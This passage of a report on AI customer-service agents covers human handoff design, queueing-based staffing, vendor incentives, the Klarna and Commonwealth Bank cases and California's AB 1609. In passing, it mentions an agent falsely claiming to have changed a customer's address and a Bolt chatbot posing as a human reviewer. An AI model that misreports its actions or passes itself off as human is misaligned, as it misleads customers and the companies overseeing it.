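A better estimate of p_a would not solve this problem, because even a perfectly calibrated agent would still use the provider's costs. Letting the user decide helps with both flaws. Users often notice that the agent has misunderstood them before the agent does, and they know how much the outcome matters to them. A $40 refund may be trivial to one customer but determine whether another can buy food that week.

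### Designing the exit

If users are to decide when to switch to a person, they need that option throughout the conversation, because the agent can go wrong at any point. A text agent can keep a button for this on screen, and a phone agent can mention the option at the start and again after each failure. Soni, in Contact Center Pipeline, suggests that customers should need no more than two steps to reach a person after a failure.

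The agent should recognise a request for a person however it is worded. One of Elliott's readers gets through by typing "representative", several times if necessary, but someone who types "this isn't working" or "can I talk to somebody" wants the same thing. The system's other filters should also let the request through. NatWest's agent blocks messages that are not in English, so a customer who asks for a person in Polish may not trigger a handoff. On the phone, being able to reach a person by pressing a key such as zero would help people with severe dysarthria, whose speech the agent may never recognise.

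Users should not have to give a reason for asking to speak to a person. Someone whose problem the agent can't understand will struggle to explain to it why they need a person. Routing works better with some information, so the agent can ask what the call is about, as long as it transfers the user whatever the answer, even if the answer is "I don't know."

Users lose time while they wait, so the agent should tell them how long the wait is before they choose. The earlier survey evidence suggests that many people who prefer a person will not wait long for one. The system should also keep the user's place in the queue. Pollick should have been able to close the chat, answer the door and return to the same place, or take a callback that stayed open until someone reached her.

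A service should offer a plain form alongside the agent. The form lets people put their case in writing when no staff are on duty, and it suits those who find a conversation difficult. A person has to read each submission, because otherwise the people who use the form are just left waiting.

The people who receive these cases need the power to reverse the agent's decisions. If an employee can only repeat the agent's answer, p_h equals p_a, the left side of the decision rule is zero, and the handoff takes time and money without improving the outcome. Pollick needed someone who could refund $125 without asking another department. Employees can have limits on their authority, but they should be able to pass a case that exceeds those limits, along with its record, to someone who can resolve it.

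### Does an easy exit waste a good agent?

One objection to giving people an easy way to reach a person is that they will use it to skip an agent that would have solved their problem in a minute, and there is evidence that they do. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, ran online experiments in which participants' choices affected their pay. *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, the published version of the study, reports that people used the chatbot less than they would have if they had only wanted to save time. Much of this came from what the study calls gatekeeper aversion, a reluctance to start with a stage that might fail and lead to a second.

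Skipping the agent also lengthens the queue for other people, as happened at the Gordon House surgery. An agent that takes on routine work can help even people who never speak to it. On Taobao, workers who supervised the agent got ratings 0.09 points higher (out of 5) on the chats they handled alone. Wang and colleagues found that these workers switched away from such chats less often.

But gatekeeper aversion is partly a fear of getting stuck, and hiding the way to reach a person gives people more reason for it. Kagan and colleagues propose, among other remedies, faster access to a person for customers whom the chatbot has failed. IADS's *A clear path to a live agent grows trust in AI* (2026) reports a survey by Five9 in which 55% of consumers trusted AI customer service when there was a clear path to a person, compared with about a quarter when there was none. Five9 sells contact-centre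 software, and what people say about trust may not match what they do. Still, Gartner found that few customers would try a chatbot again after a bad experience, so customers who get stuck with a company's agent today may avoid a much better one next year.

The decision rule shows roughly how often a service can afford to let people skip its agent. In the earlier example, sending a $20 case to a person loses $6.60, because the handoff costs $8 and the person's extra accuracy is worth $1.40. Sending a $2,000 case to a person gains $132 after costs, enough to cover the loss on 20 of the $20 cases. A bank or a benefits office, where a mistake can cost someone a month's rent, should therefore let many people skip the agent. A shop that mostly answers questions about opening hours has a much stronger reason to steer people towards its agent, at least until the agent has failed.

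A service can also reduce the waste without making it harder to reach a person. When someone asks for a person, the system can put them in the queue straight away, tell them the wait is 12 minutes, and offer to let the agent keep working on the problem in the meantime. Some people will accept, as most job applicants in the Philippines did when they could choose between an AI interviewer now and a recruiter later. If the agent solves the problem before an employee is free, the user leaves the queue without using any staff time.

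## Paying for and staffing the human path

All of this depends on an employee becoming free, and the Gordon House surgery did not have enough staff for that. Call centres usually calculate how many staff they need with a formula from Agner Krarup Erlang, a Danish mathematician who studied telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century.

### How long callers wait

The formula, known as Erlang C, uses the number of calls an hour, their average length and the number of staff. Sixty calls an hour at ten minutes each create ten hours of work every hour. Ten people could just keep up if each call arrived as another ended. Real calls bunch together, so a call centre needs spare staff, and even then some callers wait.

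Call the hourly workload a, the number of staff c and the average call length T. The chance P that a caller has to wait at all is

P = X / (S + X)

where X is (a^c / c!) × c / (c − a), and S is the sum of a^k / k! for every whole number k from 0 to c − 1. P then gives the length of the wait:

mean wait = P × T / (c − a)

share of callers waiting longer than t = P × e^(−(c − a) × t / T)

If 12 people answer the sixty calls, P is 0.449 and the mean wait is 0.449 × 10 / 2, or about 2.2 minutes. About 2% of callers wait more than 15 minutes, the limit in the California law that PYMNTS describes. The table compares this team with others.

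| Calls an hour | Average length | Staff | Time staff are busy | Mean wait | Callers waiting over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 min | 12 | 83% | 2.2 min | 2% |
| 30 | 10 min | 6 | 83% | 5.9 min | 13% |
| 30 | 10 min | 7 | 71% | 1.6 min | 2% |
| 60 | 11 min | 12 | 92% | 7.6 min | 18% |
| 30 | 15 min | 6 | 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |
| 30 | 15 min | 10 | 75% | 1.8 min | 3% |

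The team of six is as busy as the team of twelve, but its callers wait more than twice as long. Both teams have a sixth of their capacity to spare, which is two people on the larger team and one on the smaller, so the smaller team takes twice as long to clear the same backlog. If an AI agent takes half of a company's calls and the company halves its staff, the remaining callers can therefore wait much longer, even though the remaining staff are no busier than before.

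Hiring a seventh person fixes this. At $6 of staff time per ten-minute call, as in the earlier example, that person costs the company $36 an hour. But the benefit goes to the thirty callers, who together save more than two hours of waiting.

Erlang C assumes that calls arrive at a steady average rate and that nobody hangs up. Neither is true of a doctor's surgery where 25 people ring at exactly eight. A sudden rush makes waits longer than the formula predicts, while callers who give up make them shorter for everyone else. A manager who sees a shorter queue than expected should check how many callers hung up.

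### The calls that are left

The calls that reach staff also last longer on average, because the AI agent handles the easy ones. When staff are already busy, a small increase in call length makes waits much longer. In the table, one extra minute per call raises the mean wait for the team of twelve from 2.2 minutes to 7.6.

Suppose half of the original sixty calls were simple and averaged five minutes, and the other half were difficult and averaged fifteen. An agent then takes over all the simple calls. The manager sees that calls have halved and keeps six of the twelve staff. Those six can finish at most 24 difficult calls an hour, but 30 arrive, so the queue grows by six callers every hour until people give up or the line closes.

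The company needs ten staff, down from twelve, to get the wait back to about two minutes. The agent took half the calls, but those calls made up only a quarter of the work. A business case that multiplies the number of contained calls by the average cost of a call will therefore overstate the saving, because the calls the agent contained cost less than average.

### Why companies understaff the path

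If each contact handled by staff costs $6, a company with 100,000 contacts a month saves $6,000 a month for every percentage point it keeps away from staff. It saves the same amount whether the AI agent solved those 1,000 problems or the customers gave up, and it also keeps the money from any refunds they stopped pursuing.

Waiting also rations access to employees, as a fee would. When a phone line is free and more people want an employee than the company can serve, people with time to wait get through, and they are not necessarily the ones with the most at stake. A manager who meets targets for staff costs and containment (the share of contacts handled without an employee) will produce a long queue, even without planning to.

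Dukes and Zhu (2019), in *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, modelled how a company can profit from making compensation harder to get. In their model, the first employee a customer reaches has limited authority to pay out. A customer who wants more has to escalate to a manager, and the time and annoyance involved (the "hassle cost") deter some people. Their plain-language account, *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), describes a call centre where staff could offer only a replacement or news of an order, and told callers who insisted on a refund to ring the company's US headquarters during business hours.

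A hypothetical example shows how this saves money. Suppose the first employee can offer up to $20, and escalating costs most customers $30 in time and trouble. A customer owed $40 would gain only $20 more by escalating, so she takes the offer. A customer owed $100 would gain $80 more, so he escalates. But escalating might cost $90 for someone who is paid by the hour and can't make calls at work, so she would accept the $20 even if she were owed $100.

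Dukes and Zhu argue that the hassle of dealing with customer service falls unevenly, citing studies in which women, African Americans and Latinos may face more of it. Customers who find the hassle more burdensome are less likely to escalate their complaints.

One defence of the practice is that hassle can reduce illegitimate claims, which honest customers would otherwise pay for through higher prices. The University of Minnesota, where Zhu works, reports this as a finding of the same research. But hassle also puts off people with valid claims, as the benefit programmes showed, and people who regularly make false claims may get good at escalating. The model shows only that tiers can be profitable, not that any particular company designed its queue for that purpose.

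An AI agent makes the first tier much cheaper to run, since it can turn down the same customer ten times at almost no cost. It could also make the tier unnecessary for small sums. When checking a $40 claim costs a few cents, a company has less reason to limit what the first tier can pay, and some may find it cheaper to let the agent pay small claims outright.

### What the supplier's contract rewards

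Companies often buy their AI agents from a supplier, so the supplier's incentives also matter. Zendesk bills by the "automated resolution", as defined in its *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, so it does not charge for conversations that a human finishes.

This fee slightly reduces the reward for containment for the company buying the agent. If the fee were $1.50 and an employee's time cost $6, keeping a customer with the agent would save $4.50 instead of $6. The fee increases the reward for the supplier, which earns nothing when a customer reaches a person. Zendesk therefore has a reason to build agents that solve more problems, but also to build agents that hold on to customers for longer.

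Which of these wins depends on how the contract defines a resolution. In Zendesk's more advanced product, a language model reads the conversation to check that the agent met the request. By default, it does this two hours after a chat's first message. In the basic messaging product, a conversation can count as resolved after 72 hours of silence if an AI check finds the agent's reply relevant and the customer has done something such as reach the last step of a scripted answer.

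These checks are better than counting every contained chat as a success. They would still miss an agent's false claim to have changed a customer's address, because the conversation reads well. If the customer later calls, Zendesk treats the call as a separate interaction. A buyer could ask to pay only if its own records show the change and the customer does not return with the same problem within two weeks.

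### Klarna

The record at Klarna, the Swedish "buy now, pay later" company, is less dramatic than its reputation as the standard example of a company that replaced its staff with AI and then changed its mind.

Klarna stopped hiring anyone but engineers in December 2023, according to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*, and launched a customer-service agent built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. The company said the agent handled two-thirds of requests, did the work of 700 full-time staff and would improve that year's profit by $40 million.

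In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and had led to "lower quality". He promised that customers could always have a human if they wanted one. But Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that the recruitment drive had so far brought in two freelance agents. A spokesperson told her that Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and was not replacing most employees who left.

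Klarna had never closed its human path, either. When it made the announcement, it still used a few thousand outsourced agents and planned to replace them with people who would choose their own hours, as Uber drivers do. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the AI agent in 2024, found that it recited documents accurately and quickly passed him to a person, and he described it as a filter in front of customer support.

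By November 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, was saying that the company's AI agent did the work of 853 people and had saved $60 million, Customer Experience Dive reported. Klarna said customers were as satisfied with the agent as with human staff, and that repeat problems had fallen by 25%. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, said customers had complained of generic answers and that Klarna had lost people who knew the company well.

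Klarna spent $50 million on customer service and operations in the third quarter of 2025, up 19% from $42 million a year earlier. The number of active users grew by 32%, so the cost per user fell by about a tenth. The category covers more than customer service, so these figures are not enough to confirm or refute the $60 million in savings.

Klarna says there were no job losses. According to Customer Experience Dive, which had earlier reported layoffs, Siemiatkowski said in February 2026 that the company had used fewer outsourced staff, whose employers moved them to other clients. He also said that satisfaction with the new flexible workers, many of them Klarna customers, was "through the roof".

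Klarna's workforce is still shrinking in 2026. Its headcount has dropped from 7,000 to 3,000, and Fortune (2026) reports that Siemiatkowski expects fewer than 2,000 by 2030, without layoffs, because about 20% of employees leave each year. He describes human service as a future "VIP experience" but also promises it to everyone who wants it. Klarna will find it hard to do both, because most customers usually can't get VIP service.

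### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

The Commonwealth Bank's reversal was smaller but more complete. In July 2025 the bank announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice agent. Campbell (2025) reports in *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* that these were half of the 90 cuts the Finance Sector Union attributed to the new system.

The bank said the voice agent had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union said calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and getting team leaders to answer the phones. Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* reports that the union took the dispute to the workplace tribunal in August. On 21 August the bank reversed the job cuts. It told Information Age that it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", that the jobs were not redundant, and that it had apologised.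 The 45 employees could stay, move to another role or take the redundancy money.

Both sides could have been right about the calls, because an agent can take 2,000 calls a week off a line while the total number of calls grows for other reasons. But 2,000 fewer calls would not obviously justify cutting 45 jobs. At ten minutes each, those calls take about 333 hours a week, which is work for perhaps 12 to 17 full-time employees once breaks, training and quiet periods are included. The calls would have to last about half an hour each to occupy 45 people.

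The bank has continued to adopt AI and cut jobs. In July 2026 it was preparing to extend its AI agent, which directs customers to the right kind of support, beyond its retail business, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports that the union had counted more than 1,000 job cuts that year by September. The bank replied that more than 500 of the people affected had moved into other roles. Many of these cuts were in technology, so they are little evidence of how many people answer the phone.

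The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reported that the heads of Australia's four largest banks were due before a parliamentary committee on 12 and 13 November, and that AI and offshore job cuts were expected to take up much of the time.

The 45 jobs were restored because employees could see the call queue and had a union to take their evidence to a tribunal. A waiting customer would have known only that their own call was taking a long time to be answered.

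### Keeping staff good at the job

Even if a company keeps enough people, they may still get worse at the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators with the rest, which tend to be the hardest. The operators also lose daily practice, so when the automatic system fails, they have to take over in an unusual situation with skills they have hardly used. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest spending on training, because people step in so rarely.

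A new call-centre employee used to learn on simple calls. After fifty address changes, she knew the software, the common exceptions and how to calm a caller down, and could start on disputed charges. If an AI agent handles every address change, her first call may be about a disputed charge. CX Today's *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service* raises a similar doubt about Klarna's flexible workers, since people who log on for a few hours may not suit the complicated cases that AI doesn't handle. Siemiatkowski's satisfaction figures suggest that these workers can do well, though the satisfied customers may have had easier problems.

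The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

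That is a large drop for three months, and it may not all be skill loss. The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop. Spotting a growth on a screen is also different from sorting out a stolen account. Service staff could lose less skill because they practise conversation all day, or more because they may stop seeing routine cases altogether, whereas the Polish doctors still did every examination themselves.

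The obvious remedy is to keep sending some routine cases to staff. Under the earlier decision rule, giving a person a $20 case that the agent could have handled loses $6.60. A service that received 1,000 such cases a day and sent 50 to staff would lose $330 a day. In return, new employees would have routine cases to learn on, and the company would have a few more people available if the agent stopped working.

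### When the agent stops working

During an outage, the staff have to take the agent's calls as well as their own. At a service that gets 300 calls an hour, for example, the agent might handle 240 and twelve employees the other 60. If each call takes ten minutes, the employees can finish at most 72 an hour, so when the agent fails, the queue grows by 228 people an hour.

After a two-hour failure, 456 people are waiting. When the agent comes back, it can probably deal with four-fifths of them, which leaves about 91 for the staff. The staff must also answer new calls and have time for only 12 extra an hour, so they need nearly eight hours to clear the backlog.

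Staff can take over from an agent only if their own systems still work. On 20 October 2025 a fault in Amazon's cloud computing centres in Virginia disrupted thousands of websites and apps, as well as Amazon Connect, a service that companies use to run their call centres. Amazon reported that callers heard busy tones, error messages or silence, that calls failed to reach employees, and that some employees could not sign in. If a company's agent relied on the same service as its staff, the fault could have disrupted both at once.

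The dependence isn't always easy to see. Zendesk builds its contact-centre product on Amazon Connect, according to its product listing on AWS, Amazon's cloud business. A Zendesk customer might therefore rely on Amazon for its phone line without having signed a contract with Amazon.

Keeping a second phone system and enough staff for 300 calls an hour would be far too expensive for most services. A cheaper plan would be to take each person's name, number and any deadline through a recorded message and a basic form, both hosted with a different supplier. Employees could then call back people with urgent cases and leave the rest for the agent to handle once it is working again. A benefits office can also extend its deadlines by a day, which costs almost nothing and protects people who never got through.

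### When customers send their own agents

Customers can also use software to deal with companies. Some phones can wait on hold and alert their owner when a person answers. Google has offered this feature, Hold for Me, on its Pixel phones since 2020, and Apple added a similar one to iPhones in 2025. Newer assistants are designed to handle the task itself. On 17 November 2026 Klarna gave a small group of users an assistant that is meant to help with returns and bookings, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant*.

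These tools weaken rationing by queue, because callers don't give up when a tool does the waiting for them. Suppose 80 people an hour call the team of twelve and 20 of them usually hang up before they get through. The team can handle the other 60. If everyone used these tools, all 80 would stay in the queue, but the team can finish only 72 calls an hour, so the queue would grow by eight people an hour. The company could hire four more people, which would cut the mean wait to about a minute and a half. Otherwise, it would need another way to decide who gets served.

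Dukes and Zhu's tiers would stop saving money for the same reason. If a customer's assistant can escalate a $40 claim while she is at work, her hassle cost falls from $30 to nearly nothing, and she collects the other $20. People with high hassle costs gain the most if they have an assistant. Those without one could end up worse off, because they would share a longer queue with assistants that can wait indefinitely. Some of the extra claims will be false, since assistants make those easier to pursue too.

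Hold features also use some staff time, because the employee has to wait while the caller picks up the phone again. If that added 30 seconds to every ten-minute call, callers' mean wait for the team of twelve would rise from 2.2 minutes to 3.9.

A callback gives the customer the same freedom without tying up a phone line, and the company can spread the calls over quieter hours. Reliable callbacks remove most of the reason to use a hold feature. With no queue to discourage callers, the company also has to staff for everyone who asks.

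Some companies will try to block these assistants. Major banks are moving to stop AI agents from accessing customers' accounts, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. They have good reason to be careful, because thieves can also use software to make calls. But a blanket ban would stop a customer with severe dysarthria from using an assistant to speak for her. A bank could let her register the assistant in advance and limit what it may do, much as banks already do for relatives who manage someone else's account.

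## United States law on reaching a human agent

California's Right to Human Customer Service Act (AB 1609) requires large companies to let customers ask for a person and to make a good faith effort to provide one. Lawmakers acted because a company that saves money when callers give up has little reason to shorten its queue. The governor signed the act on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Other American rules on reaching a person are narrower or are still proposals.

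### Who can ask for a person

AB 1609 applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally. It protects California residents, as determined by the address on their account. In an April 2026 letter, the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2026), complained that an earlier version seemed to cover Californians studying in New York. Under the final text, such a student is covered if her account still has a California address. The Act also covers service to prospective customers, but it does not specify how the address test applies to someone without an account.

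The Act does not cover public bodies or smaller businesses, so it would not help Rosa, the cleaner claiming housing benefit from her city, or a patient calling a small medical practice.

The Act also covers only services that customers pay for. It excludes "services or parts of services" that offer a free option with a chance to pay later. If a music app has a free version and a $10 monthly subscription, it is unclear whether the exclusion applies only to people using the free version or to the whole app. The first reading fits better with the rest of the definition, which depends on whether the customer pays, but a company could argue for the second.

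Several industries won exemptions. Hospitals are exempt for almost everything they discuss with patients, including appointments, insurance and bills. Credit reporting agencies are exempt altogether. Phone and water services are exempt if they are subject to the state utility regulator's service rules and comply with them. Lines that serve only employees or other businesses are also exempt.

In *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots* (2026), the technology writer Cory Doctorow complains that the Act's exemptions protect the worst offenders. This is fair for hospital billing departments and credit reporting agencies. But he also lists utilities in general, and the Act does not exempt gas or electricity companies.

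### What companies must provide

During business hours, a covered company must offer a simple way to ask for a person on every platform it uses for customer service. A company complies if customers can ask through "commonly understood commands, prompts, menu selections, or verbal requests". The June version of the bill, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), required the feature to be clear and conspicuous as well as simple. The final text requires only that it be simple, so a chatbot with no visible button would probably comply if it responded to the word "representative". A phone line that recognised only spoken requests might also comply, although a caller with severe dysarthria could not use it. That caller might still have a claim under disability law, because the Act leaves other laws in place.

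Once a customer asks for a person, the company must make a good faith effort either to connect them to one within 15 minutes or to give them a specific appointment, within one business day, at which a person will call or connect. A pharmacy can instead return the call within one business hour.

A company can comply with the Act without answering within 15 minutes, although Doctorow describes it as a right to reach a person in that time. If a man discovers on a Friday afternoon that someone has emptied his account, his bank can book a call for Monday afternoon. Many customers would prefer an appointment to a long hold, but a Monday call could come too late to stop the thief.

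After a person answers, the company must make a good faith effort to limit each hold to 15 minutes and total time on hold or in escalation queues to an hour. These limits matter when the first employee has to transfer the call.

The Act defines business hours as the hours when a company customarily provides customer service, including ten hours a day over a five-day week or eight hours a day over a seven-day week. It is unclear whether a company that staffs its phones for six hours a day must now extend those hours. An AI agent that runs all night raises another problem, because the company is arguably providing customer service at 3 a.m. with nobody there to take a handoff.

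The Act defines a customer service chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language and helps customers with goods or services. This definition clearly covers AI agents but does not cover menus of buttons. A company may not present its chatbot as human, and it must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would probably be misled. A Bolt customer described a chatbot that posed as a human reviewer, which would break this rule in California.

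The Act's biggest gap is that the person who answers does not need any power to solve the problem. Any employee, contractor or representative who provides customer service counts. In a June 2026 letter, *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots*, CalChamber and 18 other industry groups asked legislators to clarify whether any live representative would do, or only one able to resolve the issue. The final text does not require that ability. A company could therefore connect someone in Amy Pollick's position to an employee who cannot refund her $125. If she wanted a person to reconsider a decision, she would have to rely on other law, such as California's separate rules on automated decisions.

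### How five minutes became fifteen

The original bill was much stricter. Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur introduced it in January 2026, promising a live representative within five minutes, according to his office's *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act* (2026). The January text only outlined the plan, and legislators added most of the details in March.

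| | Bill in March 2026 | Act as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a person | 5 minutes | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day* |
| Longest single hold | 5 minutes | 15 minutes* |
| Total time on hold | 10 minutes | 1 hour* |
| Hours | 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. every day | 10 hours a day for five days, or 8 hours a day for seven |
| Phone line | Online businesses must offer one | Businesses without one on 1 January 2027 need not add one |
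| Free services | Not excluded | Excluded |
| Regulations | Attorney General may write them | No such power |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 per violation | $5,000 for the first violation, $10,000 for each later one |

*The company must make a good faith effort to meet these limits.

Legislators weakened the bill most in April, when they tripled the time limit and added the words "good faith effort". According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), the new wording significantly reduced the burden on businesses. Legislators added appointments and the lower first penalty in June.

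One change, however, made the bill stricter. The March version would have made a company liable only for a "pattern or practice" of violations, but under the final text a single violation is enough. CalChamber asked legislators to limit penalties to repeated or wilful failures, but they refused. The final version passed the Assembly by 58 votes to 18 and the Senate by 29 to 9.

### The dispute over the clock

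CalChamber argued that rigid time limits would push employees to hurry, causing mistakes, stress and security lapses. It also said companies need to be free to answer urgent calls first. *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), testimony from the libertarian Reason Foundation, also called the five-minute version too rigid.

The worry that employees will rush callers is reasonable. The Act does not limit how long a call may last, but shorter calls are the cheapest way to shorten a queue. In the earlier example of twelve employees taking sixty calls an hour, one extra minute per call more than tripled the mean wait. A manager who cannot hire anyone will be tempted to hurry callers off the phone. Appointments relieve some of this pressure and let a company take a fraud report immediately while scheduling a routine question for the next day.

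Opponents also said that the bill would raise costs and therefore prices. The queueing formula gives a rough estimate of how much companies saved when the limit was raised from five minutes to fifteen. With twelve employees, about 2% of callers wait more than 15 minutes and 17% wait more than five. Reducing the share who wait more than five minutes to about 2% would take fourteen employees, or a sixth more staff. At ten times the call volume, the 15-minute standard would take about 103 employees and the five-minute one about 106, a difference of only about 3%. Since the Act covers only large companies, even the original limit might have cost many of them less than its critics feared. It would have cost more for companies that have to split their staff into small specialist teams, for example by language.

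CalChamber warned that companies might have to staff for peak demand at all times unless the law allowed callbacks and scheduled appointments. The final Act allows appointments, though companies still need enough staff to keep them.

Another objection was that one rule cannot suit very different services. Internet Works, an industry group, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that a free app, a paid subscription, a business tool and an online marketplace would all face identical rules. Legislators partly addressed this by excluding free services and lines for business customers. A bank and a clothing shop of the same size still face the same time limits, even though a day's delay can do much more harm at the bank.

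Internet Works and CalChamber also argued that the phone is often a poor way to solve account problems. Customers may need to upload documents to prove who they are, and recorded calls can contain sensitive information. These are good reasons to let companies provide human help by chat, which the final Act does.

CalChamber also wanted the duty to apply only when a chatbot could not address the customer's concern. Legislators did not accept this, so a customer can ask for a person straight away. That will waste some staff time, because people tend to avoid chatbots even when they would be quicker. But under CalChamber's condition, someone would have had to decide whether the chatbot had failed. If the company decided, a customer like Pollick could remain stuck while the company's records showed that the chatbot was still helping her.

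The Communications Workers of America, District 9, a union that represents customer service workers, sponsored the bill. It replied that failing to reach help is more than an inconvenience, since people can lose access to health care or work. Frank Arce, the district's vice president, also argued that human support is more efficient and better for privacy, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur. AI agents handle many routine requests faster than people do, which weakens his efficiency argument. The union's case is stronger for requests that agents cannot handle.

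The unions also wanted to protect jobs, but the Act does little to guarantee that. A company can meet its duties with contractors, and the Act does not require them to work in California or even in the United States.

Doctorow responds to the cost argument by saying that companies could avoid hiring more staff if they made fewer mistakes. He adds that if chatbots are as good as companies claim, customers will choose them freely. The job applicants in the Philippines mostly picked an AI interviewer, which gives his claim some support, but customers who have been trapped by a bad chatbot may refuse to try a good one.

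### What "good faith effort" leaves enforceable

Some duties in the Act do not depend on good faith. A covered company must provide the exit and must not pass off a chatbot as a person. If it sells online and has a phone line, it must also post its customer service number clearly on its website. A prosecutor can check all of these by using the service. The posting rule is useful because companies often hide the number when they want people to use an AI agent.

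The time limits are harder to enforce. A company satisfies the good faith requirement by following "commercially reasonable and practicable" standards, as long as these are "designed and intended" to meet the Act's limits. A 40-minute wait therefore does not prove a violation, and a prosecutor would have to examine how the company planned its service.

The earlier staffing examples show when a company might have a good defence for long waits. A company whose team of twelve answers 98% of callers within 15 minutes has a good defence if an unexpected rush makes some people wait longer. A company with only six employees for thirty difficult calls an hour lacks a good defence, because its queue will keep growing. Offering appointments would not help, since no employee would be free to keep them.

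CalChamber wanted legislators to delete "designed and intended" because the phrase would make courts examine a company's motives. Legislators kept it, and it may be the most useful phrase prosecutors have because it makes internal evidence relevant, such as a forecast showing that the queue would never clear or a manager's bonus for keeping callers away from staff.

Prosecutors first need a reason to investigate. The January outline would have required companies to track their compliance, but the Act does not require them to record or publish waiting times. Doctorow points out that customers who record calls as evidence could get into legal trouble themselves, because California requires everyone on a call to consent. They can still keep screenshots of chats and a phone log showing how long they waited, although the log cannot show when they asked for a person.

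It is also unclear how to count violations. CalChamber asked legislators to rule out per-customer and per-call penalties, but the final text neither does so nor defines a violation. Suppose a company fails 1,000 customers in a month. If each customer counts as a violation, the maximum penalty is just under $10 million. If the whole failure counts as one violation, the maximum is $5,000, about what the company would spend on staff to answer 833 calls at $6 each. That is at most 0.001% of annual revenue for any company the Act covers.

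Only public prosecutors, not customers, can sue under the Act. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites an estimate that enforcement would cost the state's Department of Justice at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, or nothing if the department chose not to enforce the Act. The Act does not fund enforcement. Customers who lose money might try to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices in general, but courts would have to decide whether they can.

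The Act also excuses companies that cannot comply because of emergencies, including computer and telecoms outages. This excuse is fair when the phones are down, but a company might also claim it when only its AI agent has failed and it has too few employees left to take calls. The prosecutor could reply that the agent's failure was foreseeable.

### Could a company escape by dropping its chatbot?

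Internet Works predicted that companies would replace AI tools with static help pages and forums, because offering a chatbot to even a few users could oblige them to provide human support to everyone. That prediction fitted the bill in April, when the Assembly committee described it as covering only businesses that offered a chatbot. Legislators had removed this condition by June, as CalChamber complained in its letter. Under the final Act, a company that drops its chatbot avoids the disclosure rules but must still let customers ask for a person on its other platforms, including automated phone menus.

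Closing a phone line is a more promising way to avoid the Act's phone requirement. The Act does not require phone service from a company that has none on 1 January 2027, as long as its customers can promptly connect with a person in some other way. The June version set this date at 1 January 2026. The later date lets companies close their lines up to the day the Act takes effect and still qualify. A company that closes its line after that cannot rely on this protection, although nothing in the Act plainly orders it to keep the line open.

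A company could also steer people towards email, web forms and voicemail, where the 15-minute limit does not apply. It probably could not offer only those, because customers would then have no prompt way to reach a person. But it could make the live chat much harder to find than the form, since the exit from that chat no longer has to be conspicuous.

Most large companies will probably find it easier to add a handoff. PYMNTS reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys, which sell customer service software, are building handoffs into their AI products. The main remaining expense is staff.

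### Food delivery and New York City

California already had a narrower rule for food delivery apps. AB 578, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a delivery platform to let customers reach a person when its automated system cannot address their concern. This is much like the condition CalChamber wanted in AB 1609. AB 578 also requires a full refund when an order never arrives or the wrong one is delivered. The refund rule may help customers more than access to a person does, because it gives employees less room to refuse a refund.

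In November 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed rules on automated customer service, which were still a proposal in early December. *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*, a summary by the law firm Ashurst Perkins Coie, explains that a company would commit a deceptive trade practice if its chatbot or phone menu did not open with a clear notice that it is automated. California requires disclosure only for chatbots that are likely to mislead people. Disclosure helps people decide whether to trust an automated system, but it does not alone get them to a person.

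### Federal law

Since May 2024, the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 has required airlines to give passengers free access to a live agent at any hour. Live chat and text messaging count, so passengers are not guaranteed a phone call, and the law does not set a limit in minutes on the wait. Round-the-clock access suits travel better than California's business hours do, because someone whose flight is cancelled at midnight needs a new seat before the next working day.

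Large airlines may also argue that AB 1609 cannot apply to them, because the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from regulating airline services. Courts have disagreed about how much "services" covers, so the outcome is uncertain.

Two senators introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in 2025. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes it, the bill would require workers answering a call to disclose their location, AI systems to disclose that they are AI, and both to transfer the customer to a call centre in the United States on request. It would go further than California on jobs by barring companies that move call centre work abroad from new federal grants and loans. In June 2026 the committee described federal efforts on this problem as unsuccessful so far. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

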